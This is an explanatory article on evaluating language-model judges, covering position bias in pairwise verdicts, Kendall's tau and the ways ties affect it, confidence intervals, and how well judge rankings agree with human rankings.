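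The direction of the bias often changed too. A negative fairness score means the judge favours the first slot, and a positive score means it favours the second. Google's Gemma 3n went from −0.07 on MT-Bench to 0.40 on DevBench, and GPT-4 went from 0.02 to −0.13. But GPT-4o scored −0.12 on both, and Qwen 2.5 7B also favoured the first slot on both. A correction that subtracts a fixed first-slot preference would therefore help some judges on a new task and harm others. The benchmarks also use different prompts and opponents, so it isn't clear how much of the change comes from the tasks themselves.

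### Close pairs and long responses

Shi and colleagues found that a judge's consistency rises with the quality gap between a model and its opponent. To compare this with other influences, they fitted a regression, removed one variable at a time and recorded the change in AIC, a measure that rises when a regression fits worse for its number of variables. On MT-Bench, removing the quality gap raised the AIC by 753, and removing the identity of the judge raised it by 718. On DevBench, the identity of the judge mattered much more than the quality gap. Removing it raised the AIC by 1,794, while removing the quality gap raised it by 415.

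Length had little effect on consistency. The lengths of the question and of the whole prompt were dropped from the regression, and removing response length raised the AIC by only 1 on MT-Bench and 7 on DevBench. But the regression used average lengths, so it could miss an effect that appears only in individual pairs, such as when one response is much longer than the other.

Part of the effect of the quality gap follows from how Shi and colleagues define it. They start from a model's win rate against the fixed opponent and count ties and inconsistent pairs as half a win. The gap is the distance of this rate from 0.5. If W is the number of consistent wins, L the number of consistent losses and n the number of pairs, the half-wins cancel out and

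quality gap = |W − L| / 2n

W + L can't exceed the number of consistent pairs, so the gap can't exceed half the position consistency. A judge that is consistent on only 40% of a model's pairs can't give that model a gap above 0.2, however good or bad the model is. Some of the upward slope would therefore appear even if quality didn't affect flips. The gap is also calculated from the judge's verdicts, not human ratings.

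There are still good reasons to think the effect is real. Peiyi Wang and colleagues found it using scores, and a simple model of position bias predicts it. In *BayesJudge*, a judge's log-odds of choosing X over Y are

X first: 2θ + 2β

Y first: 2θ − 2β

Here θ is the judge's preference for X over Y based on content, and β is its preference for the first slot. Suppose β is 0.5. If X is clearly better, with θ = 1.5, it beats Y 98% of the time when it comes first and 88% when it comes second, ignoring ties. If the pair is close, with θ = 0.1, the figures are 77% and 31%. The order changes the likely winner in the close pair because the slot preference is stronger than the preference based on content.

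The model simplifies by treating β as a fixed property of the judge. In Yagubyan's small study, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the first response won the majority of trials on 17 of 29 questions, which is compatible with no overall bias. Yet on 24 of the 29 questions, the verdicts leaned significantly toward one slot. The favoured slot varied between questions, so these preferences mostly cancelled out in the total. GPT-4o-mini leaned more clearly toward the first slot, which won the majority of trials on 21 of the 29 questions.

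If close pairs cause most flips, a judge's position consistency depends heavily on which pairs the tester chooses. This also matters for rankings, because closely matched systems are the hardest to order.

### Judges in 2026

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. They also turned off or limited the reasoning that some models do before answering, so the results may not hold for those models in normal use.

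Net slot preference on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The table compares eight of the judges, with repeat stability measured by Krippendorff's alpha on MT-Bench.

| Judge | Net slot preference, MT-Bench | Repeat stability | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
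| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

Qwen 3 8B's net slot preference of 0.192 is too high for its flip rate, unless ties or differences between runs inflated it. Without ties, it would mean that a net 38.4% of pairs flipped to the same slot, about twice the share that flipped at all. Qwen is one of nine judges, out of the 17 with both figures, whose net slot preference is above the limit of half their flip rate. The flip rates are the safer guide to how often order changed a verdict.

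By that measure, the average judge flipped on 9.9% of pairs on MT-Bench. This is much better than the 2023 figures, although Zheng and colleagues used harder pairs. The averages also hide large differences between models from the same company. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a net slot preference of 0.125, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.002.

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the two highest repeat stabilities and also the two highest net slot preferences. As noted earlier, a fixed slot preference is itself repeatable, so these results are compatible, although Norman and colleagues call them a paradox. MiniMax M2.7 flipped about as often as Qwen 3 8B, but it had the lowest repeat stability of the 17 judges and a small net slot preference. Many of its flips probably came from noise, while almost none of Qwen's did. Position consistency alone doesn't show this difference, because the two judges'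 scores were nearly the same (0.82 and 0.81).

Harder pairs produced more flips for most judges, but not for the strongest. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct response from a pair, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The average flip rate there was 17.3%, and Llama 3.3 70B flipped more than three times as often as on MT-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, flipped less often than on MT-Bench. A likely explanation is that a large quality gap between responses reduces flips only when the judge can detect it. A judge that misses the flaw in a proof, for example, would rate it about as highly as a correct one.

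Smaller models can do far worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested judges on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Llama 3 8B was inconsistent on 76.2% of them, Qwen 3 4B on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. These figures count half flips as inconsistent.

### Tasks on which strong judges still flip

The best judges' low flip rates don't carry over to every task. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer. The two versions in each pair share the same answer and advertised product, and differ almost only in whether the advertisement appears before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Eight judges compared the versions on six questions, such as which reads more smoothly and which they prefer overall.

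On advertisements, even the most stable judge changed its verdict after 24.4% of swaps, and the average was 31.4%. The judges included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which flipped on 11.4%, 3.8% and 3.5% of MT-Bench pairs respectively in tests by Norman and colleagues. GPT-5.4 therefore flipped at least twice as often on advertisements as on MT-Bench, and the other two at least six times as often.

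The quality-gap explanation predicts this, since the versions are almost identical. The effect of disclosure also fits this explanation. The average error was 28.9% when a label marked the advertisement as sponsored, which makes its position more obvious, and 33.9% without the label. The figures are an imperfect measure of position bias because Ai and colleagues count a change between a tie and a winner as an error, and some of the changes may be noise that would also appear if the judge saw the same order twice.

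The results for summaries in *BayesJudge* are harder to explain by close pairs alone, because the judges differed so much on the same material. The pairs come from SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries in 908 pairs, GPT-4o-mini's in 329 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's in 142. Another analysis of SummEval in the paper covers 1,000 pairs, and if these counts do too, the flip rates are about 91%, 33% and 14%. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second slot in 794 of its 908 pairs.

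Norman and colleagues had found a flip rate of only 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. Llama 4 Scout's consistency fell similarly sharply between the two benchmarks of Shi and colleagues. In both cases, a judge with an ordinary record on general questions chose the second slot almost regardless of content once the task and prompt changed. A published consistency figure is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will behave on other material, and a swap test on a sample of the new pairs is much better.

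### Do people favour a position too?

Judges are measured against human votes, and people also seem to favour a position, though the effects are mostly smaller. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators chose the second of two responses 5.1 percentage points more often than the first. This is equivalent to a net slot preference of about 0.03, less than for most of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested. It may still overstate the bias. The paper notes that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, in which case the annotators were partly responding to quality.

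Showing people some pairs in both orders avoids this problem. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of responses in several languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the options reversed. The human verdicts and the model judge's verdicts were both over 90% consistent on average. This is another sign that the choice of material matters as much as whether a person or a machine does the judging.

Human position bias can also come from a few people. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) looked for crowdworkers who favoured one side of the screen. In a task about which of two texts was harder to read, it found six among 346 workers, four favouring the left and two the right. In a task with images, it found at least 20, including one who chose the left image 90 times out of 90. Researchers can find such workers and remove their votes. When one model judges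 a whole dataset, there are no other raters to compare it with, and any preference for one position can affect every close pair.

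## How is Kendall's tau computed between two rankings?

Unlike position consistency, which compares a judge with itself, Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same items, here one from a judge and one from people. The British statistician Maurice Kendall published it in 1938, although Gustav Fechner had proposed a similar measure in 1897. Tau uses only the order of the items, so one ranking can come from marks out of 100 and the other from win rates.

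### Counting pairs

To compute tau, check every pair of items. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same item higher, and discordant if they put the two items in opposite orders. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n items. If P pairs are concordant, Q are discordant and none are tied, then

tau = (P − Q) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose people rank five systems A, B, C, D, E, and a judge ranks them B, A, C, E, D. The rankings differ in the order of A and B and of D and E, but match on the other eight pairs. Tau is therefore (8 − 2) / 10, or 0.6.

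A tau of 0.6 is easy to misread as 60% agreement, when these rankings agree on 80% of pairs. Tau is the concordant share of pairs minus the discordant share. Without ties, the two shares add up to 1, so 1 + tau is twice the concordant share, and

share of pairs in the same order = (1 + tau) / 2

Unrelated rankings agree on about half of all pairs, which gives a tau of about zero.

*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both tau and the percentage of pairs ranked in the same order for a benchmark of legal questions. It uses a variant of tau that equals the plain version when there are no ties. The main judge's ranking of 18 models and GPT-5's ranking of the same models had a tau of 0.987 and agreed on 99.35% of pairs, or all but one of the 153. In a smaller test with six models, the main judge's ranking had an average tau of 0.800 with the rankings of three legal experts, which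 corresponds to agreement on 90% of pairs.

Tau also measures how much sorting it would take to turn one ranking into the other. Swapping two neighbouring items changes the order of exactly one pair, so the smallest number of such swaps equals the number of discordant pairs, Q. The judge's order B, A, C, E, D needs two swaps to match the human order. In terms of Q,

tau = 1 − 4Q / (n(n − 1))

Every discordant pair lowers tau by the same amount. Reversing the top two of 18 models lowers it as much as reversing the bottom two, although someone choosing a model cares much more about the top, so a high tau doesn't guarantee that the judge ranked the best model first.

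Tau also depends on which items are in the ranking. In *LEXRUBRIC*, 14 of the 18 models scored above 56% and the other four scored below 18%. Of the 153 pairs of models, 56 have one model from each group, and these pairs are easy to order. A judge that could tell the two groups apart but ordered the models within each group at random would still average a tau of 56/153, or 0.37. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) found a smaller effect in a test of 75 search systems, where removing the 15 lowest-ranked systems reduced tau from 0.89 to 0.84.

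### Spearman's rho and Pearson's r

Spearman's rho, another common rank correlation, uses the distance d between an item's places in the two rankings:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Against the human order A, B, C, D, E, the orders B, C, D, E, A and C, B, A, E, D each have four discordant pairs, so tau is 0.2 for both. Rho is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, because squaring the distances gives extra weight to A's large fall from first place to last. Rho cannot be read simply as a share of pairs, and its values are not interchangeable with those of tau. In the comparison with legal experts, for example, rho was 0.886 and tau was 0.800.

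Pearson's r measures how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line, and it can be high even when many items are in the wrong order. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) compares human scores for translation systems with BLEU, a metric based on the overlap between a translation and a reference text. For 11 systems translating from German to English, r was 0.923 but tau was only 0.564, because BLEU put 12 of the 55 pairs in the wrong order. For six Finnish–English systems, r was slightly lower, at 0.903, but tau was 0.867, with only one of 15 pairs in the wrong order.

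A single extreme item can dominate Pearson's r. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an invented example in which adding one very high-scoring point raises r to 0.99, while Kendall's tau is only 0.82.

### What happens when the judge calls a tie

Two responses that share a place in the ranking for a prompt form a tied pair, which is neither concordant nor discordant. Ties can arise when a judge scores on a coarse scale or when researchers count its inconsistent verdicts as ties.

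Rankings of whole systems contain few ties. An inconsistent verdict gives each system half a win, which brings their win rates closer, but over hundreds of prompts the totals are rarely equal. How researchers handle ties therefore matters most when they compute tau separately for each prompt.

Plain tau keeps tied pairs in the denominator but gives them no credit. It can't reach 1 if there are any ties, even when the two rankings are identical. Kendall published a correction in 1945, now called tau-b:

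tau-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + H)(P + Q + J))

H is the number of pairs tied only in the human ranking, and J is the number tied only in the judge's. The first bracket is the number of pairs that the judge orders, and the second is the number that people order. Neither bracket includes pairs tied in both rankings, so identical rankings have a tau-b of 1.

Suppose people rank four responses in the order A, B, C, D, and the judge puts A first, ties B and C, and puts D last. Five of the six pairs are concordant, and the judge ties the sixth. Plain tau is 5/6, or 0.833. Tau-b is 5/√(5 × 6), or 0.913. The table compares this judge with three others.

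| Judge's order | Concordant | Discordant | Tied | Plain tau | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C level, D | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.913 |
| A, C, B, D | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| A, then B, C and D level | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.707 |

Of the last two judges, the one that orders everything and makes one mistake scores higher on plain tau, while the one that only identifies the winner scores higher on tau-b.

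When the human ranking has no ties, plain tau equals the average tau that the judge would get if someone broke its ties by tossing a coin. In the worked case, B would come ahead of C half the time, for a tau of 1, and behind C half the time, for a tau of 0.667, which averages to 0.833. The formula for the share of pairs in the same order also still holds if each tie counts as half a pair, since (1 + 0.833)/2 equals 5.5/6. It doesn't work for tau-b, where a value of 0.913 gives 96%, although the judge ordered only 83% of the pairs correctly and tied the rest.

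### How tie rules can favour a metric

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag studied this problem in machine translation, where an annual competition tests automatic metrics against expert human scores. Ties are common in the human scores because good translations often contain no errors. In their English–German data, human raters gave equal scores to 53% of pairs of translations of the same source text. GEMBA-GPT-4, a metric that asks GPT-4 for a score, tied 69.6% of these pairs, while Metric-X, a model trained to predict human scores, tied 0.7%.

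The competition had used several versions of tau. The one used in most years from 2010 to 2020 leaves out pairs that people tied and counts the metric's ties on the remaining pairs as errors. Deutsch and colleagues compared 18 metrics, including a dummy that ties every pair. Two metrics with many ties, GEMBA-GPT-4 and MaTESe, ranked first and second by tau-b but 15th and 16th by the older version. MaTESe scored −0.459 on the older version, but breaking its ties at random would have raised its score to about 0.15. Random guesses add no information about the translations, so this increase would come only from avoiding the penalty for ties.

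Tau-b has the opposite weakness when researchers average it over many source texts. If a metric gives every translation of a text the same score, tau-b is zero divided by zero, and in practice the text drops out of the average. Tying all translations of the hardest texts can therefore raise a metric's average. Deutsch and colleagues showed this by rounding Metric-X's scores into a few wide bands, which greatly raised its average tau-b but reduced the number of texts included in it.

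The same effect distorted the published comparison. MaTESe had a tau-b of 0.281 and Metric-X had 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered only 773 texts, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On the same 773 texts, Metric-X scored 0.296, higher than MaTESe's 0.281. A language-model judge benefits in the same way when it gives every response to a prompt the same mark, so a fair comparison of judges by tau-b has to use the same prompts for each.

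None of the existing versions of tau increases a metric's score for correctly predicting a tie. Suppose people give six translations scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric reverses the last two but gets the other 14 pairs right, including six ties. A second metric gives all six translations different scores, in an order consistent with the human scores, so it misses all six ties. Tau-b is almost the same for both, at 0.78 for the first metric and 0.77 for the second. Plain tau is 0.47 for the first and 0.60 for the second, and the older competition version gives the second a perfect 1.

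Deutsch and colleagues propose replacing tau with the share of pairs on which the metric matches people, counting a correct tie as a match. Metrics with finely graded scores almost never produce ties, so they also count two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, chosen for each metric to maximise its share of matches. With this measure, Metric-X ranks first and GEMBA-GPT-4 sixth. The dummy metric that ties every pair still matches people on 53.4% of pairs, only seven points below Metric-X's 60.5%, so results should be reported alongside that baseline. The best threshold can also change from one dataset to the next.

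The right way to treat ties depends partly on how people will use the judge. In best-of-n selection, a tie for first place forces a random choice, so plain tau is closer to the practical result than tau-b. If people consider many responses equally good, a measure that rewards correct ties is fairer, because ranking one of those responses above another is an error.

### One tau per prompt or one for the whole ranking

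Papers often use "Kendall's tau with human rankings" for two calculations. One computes a tau for the responses to each prompt and averages the results. The other combines the judge's verdicts over all prompts into a single ranking of systems, then computes one tau.

Suppose people rank three systems in the order A, B, C on every prompt. A judge ranks them B, A, C on the first prompt, A, C, B on the second and A, B, C on the third. The three taus are 0.33, 0.33 and 1, with an average of 0.56. But the judge's average places for A, B and C are 1.33, 2 and 2.67, so its overall ranking is A, B, C, which has a tau of 1. The mistakes cancel in the overall ranking because they affect different pairs. If the judge had ranked the systems B, A, C every time, the average tau and the tau of the overall ranking would both be 0.33.

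*LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tau both per prompt and overall for the same six models. Each model ranked all six responses to a prompt, including its own. The researchers combined these rankings into the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements and compared it with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. On 100 creative writing prompts, tau ranged from −0.600 to 0.867 and averaged 0.424, which means agreement on 71% of pairs. When the researchers averaged each model's place over all the prompts, tau was 0.867, which means agreement on 14 of 15 pairs. The overall value was also higher than the per-prompt average on the four other benchmarks for which the paper reports both.

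Cancelling errors explain only part of this gap. Chatbot Arena ranks whole systems, so every prompt has the same human ranking. A model that usually writes worse stories may write the best one for a particular prompt, and a judge that correctly ranks that story first will get a lower tau. The per-prompt figure would be a better test if people had ranked the responses to each prompt.

Computing tau for each prompt and averaging the results suits best-of-n selection, while a single tau over systems suits leaderboards. A third method ranks all responses to all prompts together. This can overstate how well a judge orders responses to the same prompt, as it did in Landesberg's data.

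### How precise is tau?

With few items, tau can take only a few values. Reversing one concordant pair moves it from P to Q, which lowers tau by 4/(n(n − 1)). This step is 0.056 for nine systems and 0.133 for the six models in *LLMs Judge Themselves*. In that paper, the overall tau is 0.867 on creative writing and 0.733 on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, a difference of one discordant pair.

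Chance can also produce a high tau. If two rankings without ties are unrelated, the average tau is zero and its variance is

2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))

The standard deviation is the square root of this.

| Items | Pairs | Effect of reversing one pair | Standard deviation of tau for unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.200 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.056 | 0.27 |
| 18 | 153 | 0.013 | 0.17 |
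| 63 | 1,953 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

With five items, a random ranking has a tau of 0.6 or more about 12% of the time. With nine, Han and Kim's value of 0.89 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is more than three standard deviations above zero, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. This shows that the judge does better than a random order, but not that it is better than a judge with a tau of 0.78. The difference between those two values corresponds to the order of just two pairs of systems.

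*Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (Gan, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) used very small rankings to choose a judge for reports on data. The researchers wrote an "easy", a "moderate" and a "harsh" grading prompt and had four annotators compare five reports for each. On a dataset of academic papers, tau averaged 0.40 for the easy judge, 0.45 for the moderate one and 0.55 for the harsh one. The researchers used the harsh judge to score all their later experiments.

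Each annotator judged ten pairs per prompt, or 40 across the four annotators. If there were no ties, the harsh judge agreed with them on 31 of the 40 and the moderate one on 29. The harsh judge's tau had a standard deviation of 0.30 across annotators. The harsh judge also came first on a second dataset, at 0.65 against 0.55 and 0.40, which is some further evidence in its favour. But the researchers picked five reports spread across each judge's own range of scores, so the judges were tested on different reports, and one may have had an easier set.

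### Bootstrap intervals

The variance formula assumes the rankings are unrelated, so a researcher who wants a margin of error for a judge that partly agrees with people can use the bootstrap instead. The bootstrap imitates collecting new data by drawing items at random from the existing data, returning each one after it is drawn, until the sample is as large as the original. Some items therefore appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher recomputes tau on each of perhaps 1,000 such samples and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

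The confidence interval depends on what the researcher resamples. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, compare resampling the systems, the documents they summarise, or both. Resampling only the documents shows how much the result might change with new documents but the same systems. This interval is too narrow if the metric will also be used on new systems, which is what most people want.

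They tested the methods by splitting the systems and documents in half, computing a 95% interval on one half, and checking whether it contained the correlation measured on the other. For rankings of systems on one collection of news summaries, using Pearson's r, the interval contained that correlation 94% of the time when both systems and documents were resampled, 80% when only systems were, and 68% when only documents were. Similarly, an interval that reflects only a change of prompts can make a judge's leaderboard result look far more certain than it is.

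Properly computed confidence intervals for tau can be very wide. ROUGE-2 scores a summary by the pairs of consecutive words it shares with a reference. When its ranking of 16 systems was compared with the human ranking, the interval for tau ran from −0.09 to 0.84, which means ROUGE-2 may misorder anywhere from about 8% to 55% of the pairs of systems. On another dataset, with 58 systems, the interval was narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74.

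Resampling systems also creates ties, because a system drawn twice ties with its own copy in both rankings. With nine systems, this affects one pair in nine on average. Plain tau still counts these pairs in its denominator, which pulls the bootstrap values towards zero, while tau-b leaves them out.

Comparing two judges requires an interval for the difference between their taus. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) explains that two metrics tested on the same items share most of their chance variation, because an easy draw of images raises both scores. Their separate intervals can therefore overlap even when one metric is better on almost every draw. To account for this, the paper computes both taus on each draw and reports an interval for the difference. It also trains each learned metric three times, because two training runs of the same metric can differ by more than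 two different metrics do.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two correlations are equal either. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) uses Spearman's rho to compare an audio judge's correlation with human raters to the correlation between human raters. The intervals overlap on seven of eight qualities, and the paper treats this as a sign that the judge performs like another human rater. For handling of accents and dialects, the interval is −0.01 to 0.29 between humans and −0.12 to 0.17 between the judge and humans. Both intervals include zero, so the overlap could mean that there is too little agreement to measure.

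### Exact-place match, the other "position consistency"

Some papers report a simpler comparison of two rankings, the share of items that hold the same place in both. *Step-by-Step Mastery* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls this share "position consistency", but "position" here means an item's place in a finished ranking, not its slot in the judge's prompt as in the swap test. A high share therefore doesn't show that the judge's verdicts would stay the same if the display order changed.

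Exact-place match can also disagree sharply with tau. The table compares four orders with the reference order A, B, C, D, E.

| Order | Discordant pairs | Tau | Exact-place match |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D, E | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| E, B, C, D, A | 7 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| B, C, D, E, A | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| E, D, C, B, A | 10 | −1 | 0.2 |

If the human ranking is A, B, C, D, E and a judge returns B, C, D, E, A, moving A to the end shifts every other item up a place. No item is then in its original place, although six of the ten pairs are still in the right order. The complete reversal scores higher on exact-place match because C stays in the middle. Swapping first and second place lowers exact-place match as much as swapping first and last.

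The expected exact-place match for a random order depends on the length of the list, but the expected tau is always zero. A random order puts one item in its correct place on average, whatever the number of items, so the expected match is 0.5 for two items, 0.2 for five and 0.1 for ten.

Ren and colleagues used both measures to test a judge that helps build training data. Their method starts with an instruction and adds five constraints one at a time, such as a required style or audience. GPT-4o writes a new response after each addition. GPT-4o, prompted separately as the judge, then compares the new response with the best one so far and picks whichever follows the updated instruction better. This comparison is needed because a new response may violate an earlier constraint while satisfying the latest one.

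For 100 starting instructions, one study compared the order of the responses with rankings by human experts. Without the judge, each new response was assumed to be better than the previous ones.

| | Without the judge | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.847 | 0.862 |
| Exact-place match | 0.743 | 0.794 |

Most of the agreement with experts therefore comes from a rule that requires no reading. The judge raises tau by 0.015, so the share of pairs in the expert order rises from 92.4% to 93.1%. If each ranking contains five responses, this is a net gain of seven or eight pairs out of 1,000. Exact-place match rises more, by 5.1 percentage points, or about 25 of 500 places.

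Ren and colleagues give no interval for either change. Reversing one pair among five responses changes tau by 0.2. If tau had a standard deviation of that size across instructions, the average over 100 instructions would have a standard error of 0.02, which is larger than the whole improvement in tau. Both conditions use the same instructions, so the error on the difference could be smaller. Resampling the 100 instructions and recomputing the difference each time would show whether that error is small enough to distinguish the judge's contribution from chance.

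## How closely do judges' rankings match human ones?

Search researchers had to decide how far to trust a ranking long before language models could act as judges. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search systems, people label the results each system returns, and those labels determine how the systems rank. Assessors often disagree about individual labels, so different assessors might produce different rankings. At TREC-8, in 1999, rankings based on different assessors' labels correlated at a tau of about 0.96, which means they put about 98% of pairs of systems in the same order.

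Agreement between two people's rankings is a useful comparison because it shows how much a ranking changes when one person replaces another. If a judge's ranking matches a person's as closely as two people's rankings match each other, using the judge loses little more accuracy than using a different person.

A fairer standard than 0.96 for any particular test is the tau between two human rankings of the same systems on the same prompts. At TREC-8 only the assessors changed, while a comparison with Chatbot Arena usually changes the prompts as well and replaces one assessor with thousands of voters. The number of systems matters too. With 18 systems, a judge can put three of the 153 pairs in the wrong order and still reach 0.96. With nine, one wrong pair lowers tau to 0.94, so only a perfect ranking would reach 0.96.

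### Prompts, judges and formats

Makers of automatic leaderboards often report a Spearman's rho of about 0.95 between their rankings and Chatbot Arena's. Gao and colleagues wanted to know what produces this agreement. AlpacaEval and Arena Hard differ in both their prompts and the form of their verdicts, so a better result for one doesn't show which difference helped.

The researchers took 18 systems that ranked highly on Chatbot Arena and used the site's ratings from 30 July 2024 as the human reference. Twelve language models judged the systems' responses to 805 AlpacaEval prompts and 500 Arena Hard prompts. The researchers varied the prompts, the judge, the format of the verdicts and the method of combining them.

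The choice of judge made the largest difference. With plain pairwise verdicts on Arena Hard, tau ranged from 0.18 for an early version of Mistral 7B to 0.84 for GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.82, agreeing with the human ranking on only two fewer pairs of systems than GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers estimated that Llama cost $0.05 per million tokens, compared with $5 for GPT-4 Turbo, but the lower figure covers electricity and not the purchase of hardware.

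The choice of prompts also affected agreement. With the same pairwise format, all twelve judges matched the human ranking better on Arena Hard than on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo's tau rose from 0.78 to 0.84, and Qwen 2.5 72B's from 0.32 to 0.69. This may be because Arena Hard uses prompts from real users, which are closer to what Arena's voters ask. The paper's results include exceptions to its claim that Arena Hard always gives the better match. For example, when Llama 3.1 70B scored responses separately and the researchers converted its scores into wins, tau was 0.73 on AlpacaEval and 0.56 on Arena Hard.

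The table gives tau for five judges on Arena Hard. All rows except the first use the Bradley–Terry model to combine results.

| Format | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, averaged | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Separate scores, converted into wins | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Pairwise, one winner | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
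| Pairwise, five-point scale | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Pairwise, against one fixed system | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o had the highest tau in the study, 0.87, which means it put 143 of 153 pairs in the human order. Its rho was 0.96, so the same ranking can look as good as the TREC-8 precedent or clearly worse, depending on which coefficient a leaderboard reports.

No format is best for every judge. Scoring each response separately works well for the two OpenAI models but badly for Llama 3.1 70B, which does much better when given both responses together. The five-point scale adds a tie option and distinguishes slightly better from much better. Gao and colleagues found that this extra detail usually makes the ranking worse, especially with open models, though Qwen 2.5 72B is an exception on Arena Hard. They suggest that weaker models have trouble following the more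 complex instructions.

Converting five-point verdicts into wins may also contribute. A "much better" verdict counts as six wins, a "slightly better" verdict as two, and a tie as one win for each side. Even a judge that always picks the right winner can therefore triple a verdict's weight by choosing "much better" over "slightly better".

Averaging scores and counting wins can also give opposite results. Suppose system X scores 0.01 points higher than Y on 90 prompts and two points lower on the other ten. X wins 90% of the comparisons, but its average is 0.19 points lower. Some judges in the study gave nearly the same score to most responses, and Gao and colleagues argue that counting wins keeps the small differences that an average loses. Counting wins raised Llama 3.1 70B's tau on AlpacaEval from 0.40 to 0.73, but it lowered tau for Qwen 2.5 72B and Mixtral on Arena Hard, so tiny differences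 in score aren't always informative.

Comparing every pair of the 18 systems on 500 prompts in both orders takes 153,000 verdicts, while scoring each response separately takes 9,000. When the researchers limited pairwise judging to 9,000 verdicts, they got better rankings by using many prompts with few comparisons each than by using few prompts with many comparisons each. Extra comparisons on one prompt reuse the same responses, so they add little information about how a system does on other prompts.

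The study's confidence intervals come from resampling only the prompts, so the small differences in the table are less certain than they look.

### Systems that people rate closely

Leaderboard users rarely need help telling an excellent system from a poor one, but developers often compare versions of the same model, which may perform almost equally well. Gao and colleagues therefore propose a version of tau that counts only pairs of systems with similar human ratings.

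The measure keeps pairs of systems whose Arena ratings differ by no more than a chosen threshold. It drops pairs whose 95% confidence intervals overlap, because human votes don't clearly separate the two systems, and computes tau-b on the rest.

As the threshold shrank, tau fell sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o judging AlpacaEval responses, tau fell by 0.25 when the systems' ratings differed by about 40 points, roughly the gap between Qwen 1.5 72B and an early GPT-4. Without ties, that means the share of pairs in the right order drops by 12.5 percentage points. Uncertain human ratings can't explain much of this drop, since the measure leaves out pairs with overlapping intervals.

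However, the results for the smallest thresholds are imprecise. The strictest setting keeps 5% of the pairs, or about eight, so reversing one pair changes tau by 0.25.

Converting rating gaps into vote shares helps explain why closely rated systems are so much harder to rank. On Arena's scale, a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds, so people prefer the higher-rated system 91% of the time, ignoring ties. With a 40-point gap, they prefer it only 56% of the time.

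Suppose a judge reverses 30% of human preferences at random and gives one verdict on each of 500 prompts. It would prefer the better system in about 66% of verdicts with the 400-point gap and 52% with the 40-point gap. Although its error rate on single verdicts is the same in both cases, the judge would almost never rank the wrong system first with the 400-point gap, because the wider gap leaves much more room for error. With the 40-point gap, it would do so about 15% of the time.

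Kendall's tau is higher when the ranked systems differ widely in quality, even if the judge is no better. Two published taus are therefore comparable only if the systems behind them have a similar spread in quality.

More recent results from Arena suggest that a specialised judge can separate much closer systems. To test AutoEval, the reward model that now supplies provisional scores, Arena trained a version on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The correlation between its ranking and the one from live votes was above 0.98. Arena doesn't say which coefficient it used, so this figure can't be compared with the tau of 0.96 from TREC-8.

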